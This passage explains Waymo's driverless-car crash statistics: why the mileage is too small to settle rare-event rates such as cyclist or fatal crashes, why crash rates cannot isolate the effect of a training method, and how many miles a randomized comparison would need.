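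Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent, close to the 82 percent that Waymo reports in its own comparison. But about half of the Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside, so fewer people could have been injured.

The study doesn't cover enough miles to show whether Waymo cars have fewer of the rarer crashes than human drivers do. Waymo cars had three crashes with cyclists, and their rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent of the human rate to almost four times that rate. They had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 over 50 million miles, and at that rate the chance of having none is about one in three. It would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that Waymo's rate was lower.

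The results apply only to Waymo, because no other company publishes the mileage needed to calculate a rate. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, warns that the present reporting system can't support continuous monitoring as the fleets grow. Crash rates also can't reveal faults that haven't caused crashes, such as the school-bus violations. The data end in 2024, before those violations began, but later data would not have revealed them either.

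A low crash rate also doesn't show how much any training method contributed to it. Waymo's cars also rely on lidar, detailed maps, a separate check on their trajectories, remote staff and limits on where they drive. Between 2021 and 2024, the company changed its software many times and expanded to new cities. Its crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. Even if the improvement is real, better training is only one possible reason for it.

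To isolate the effect of a training method, a company could give two versions of the driving model to randomly chosen cars in the same city at the same time. Releasing software in stages already creates a similar comparison for a few days. But crashes are too rare for this to work well. If the new version reduced Waymo's crash rate of 1.28 per million miles by a fifth, each version would have to drive about 275 million miles for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. In December 2025, Waymo put its total at well over 100 million driverless miles. Engineers will mostly have to compare training methods by counting more frequent events, such as hard braking or driving too close to a cyclist, and then show separately that those events predict crashes.
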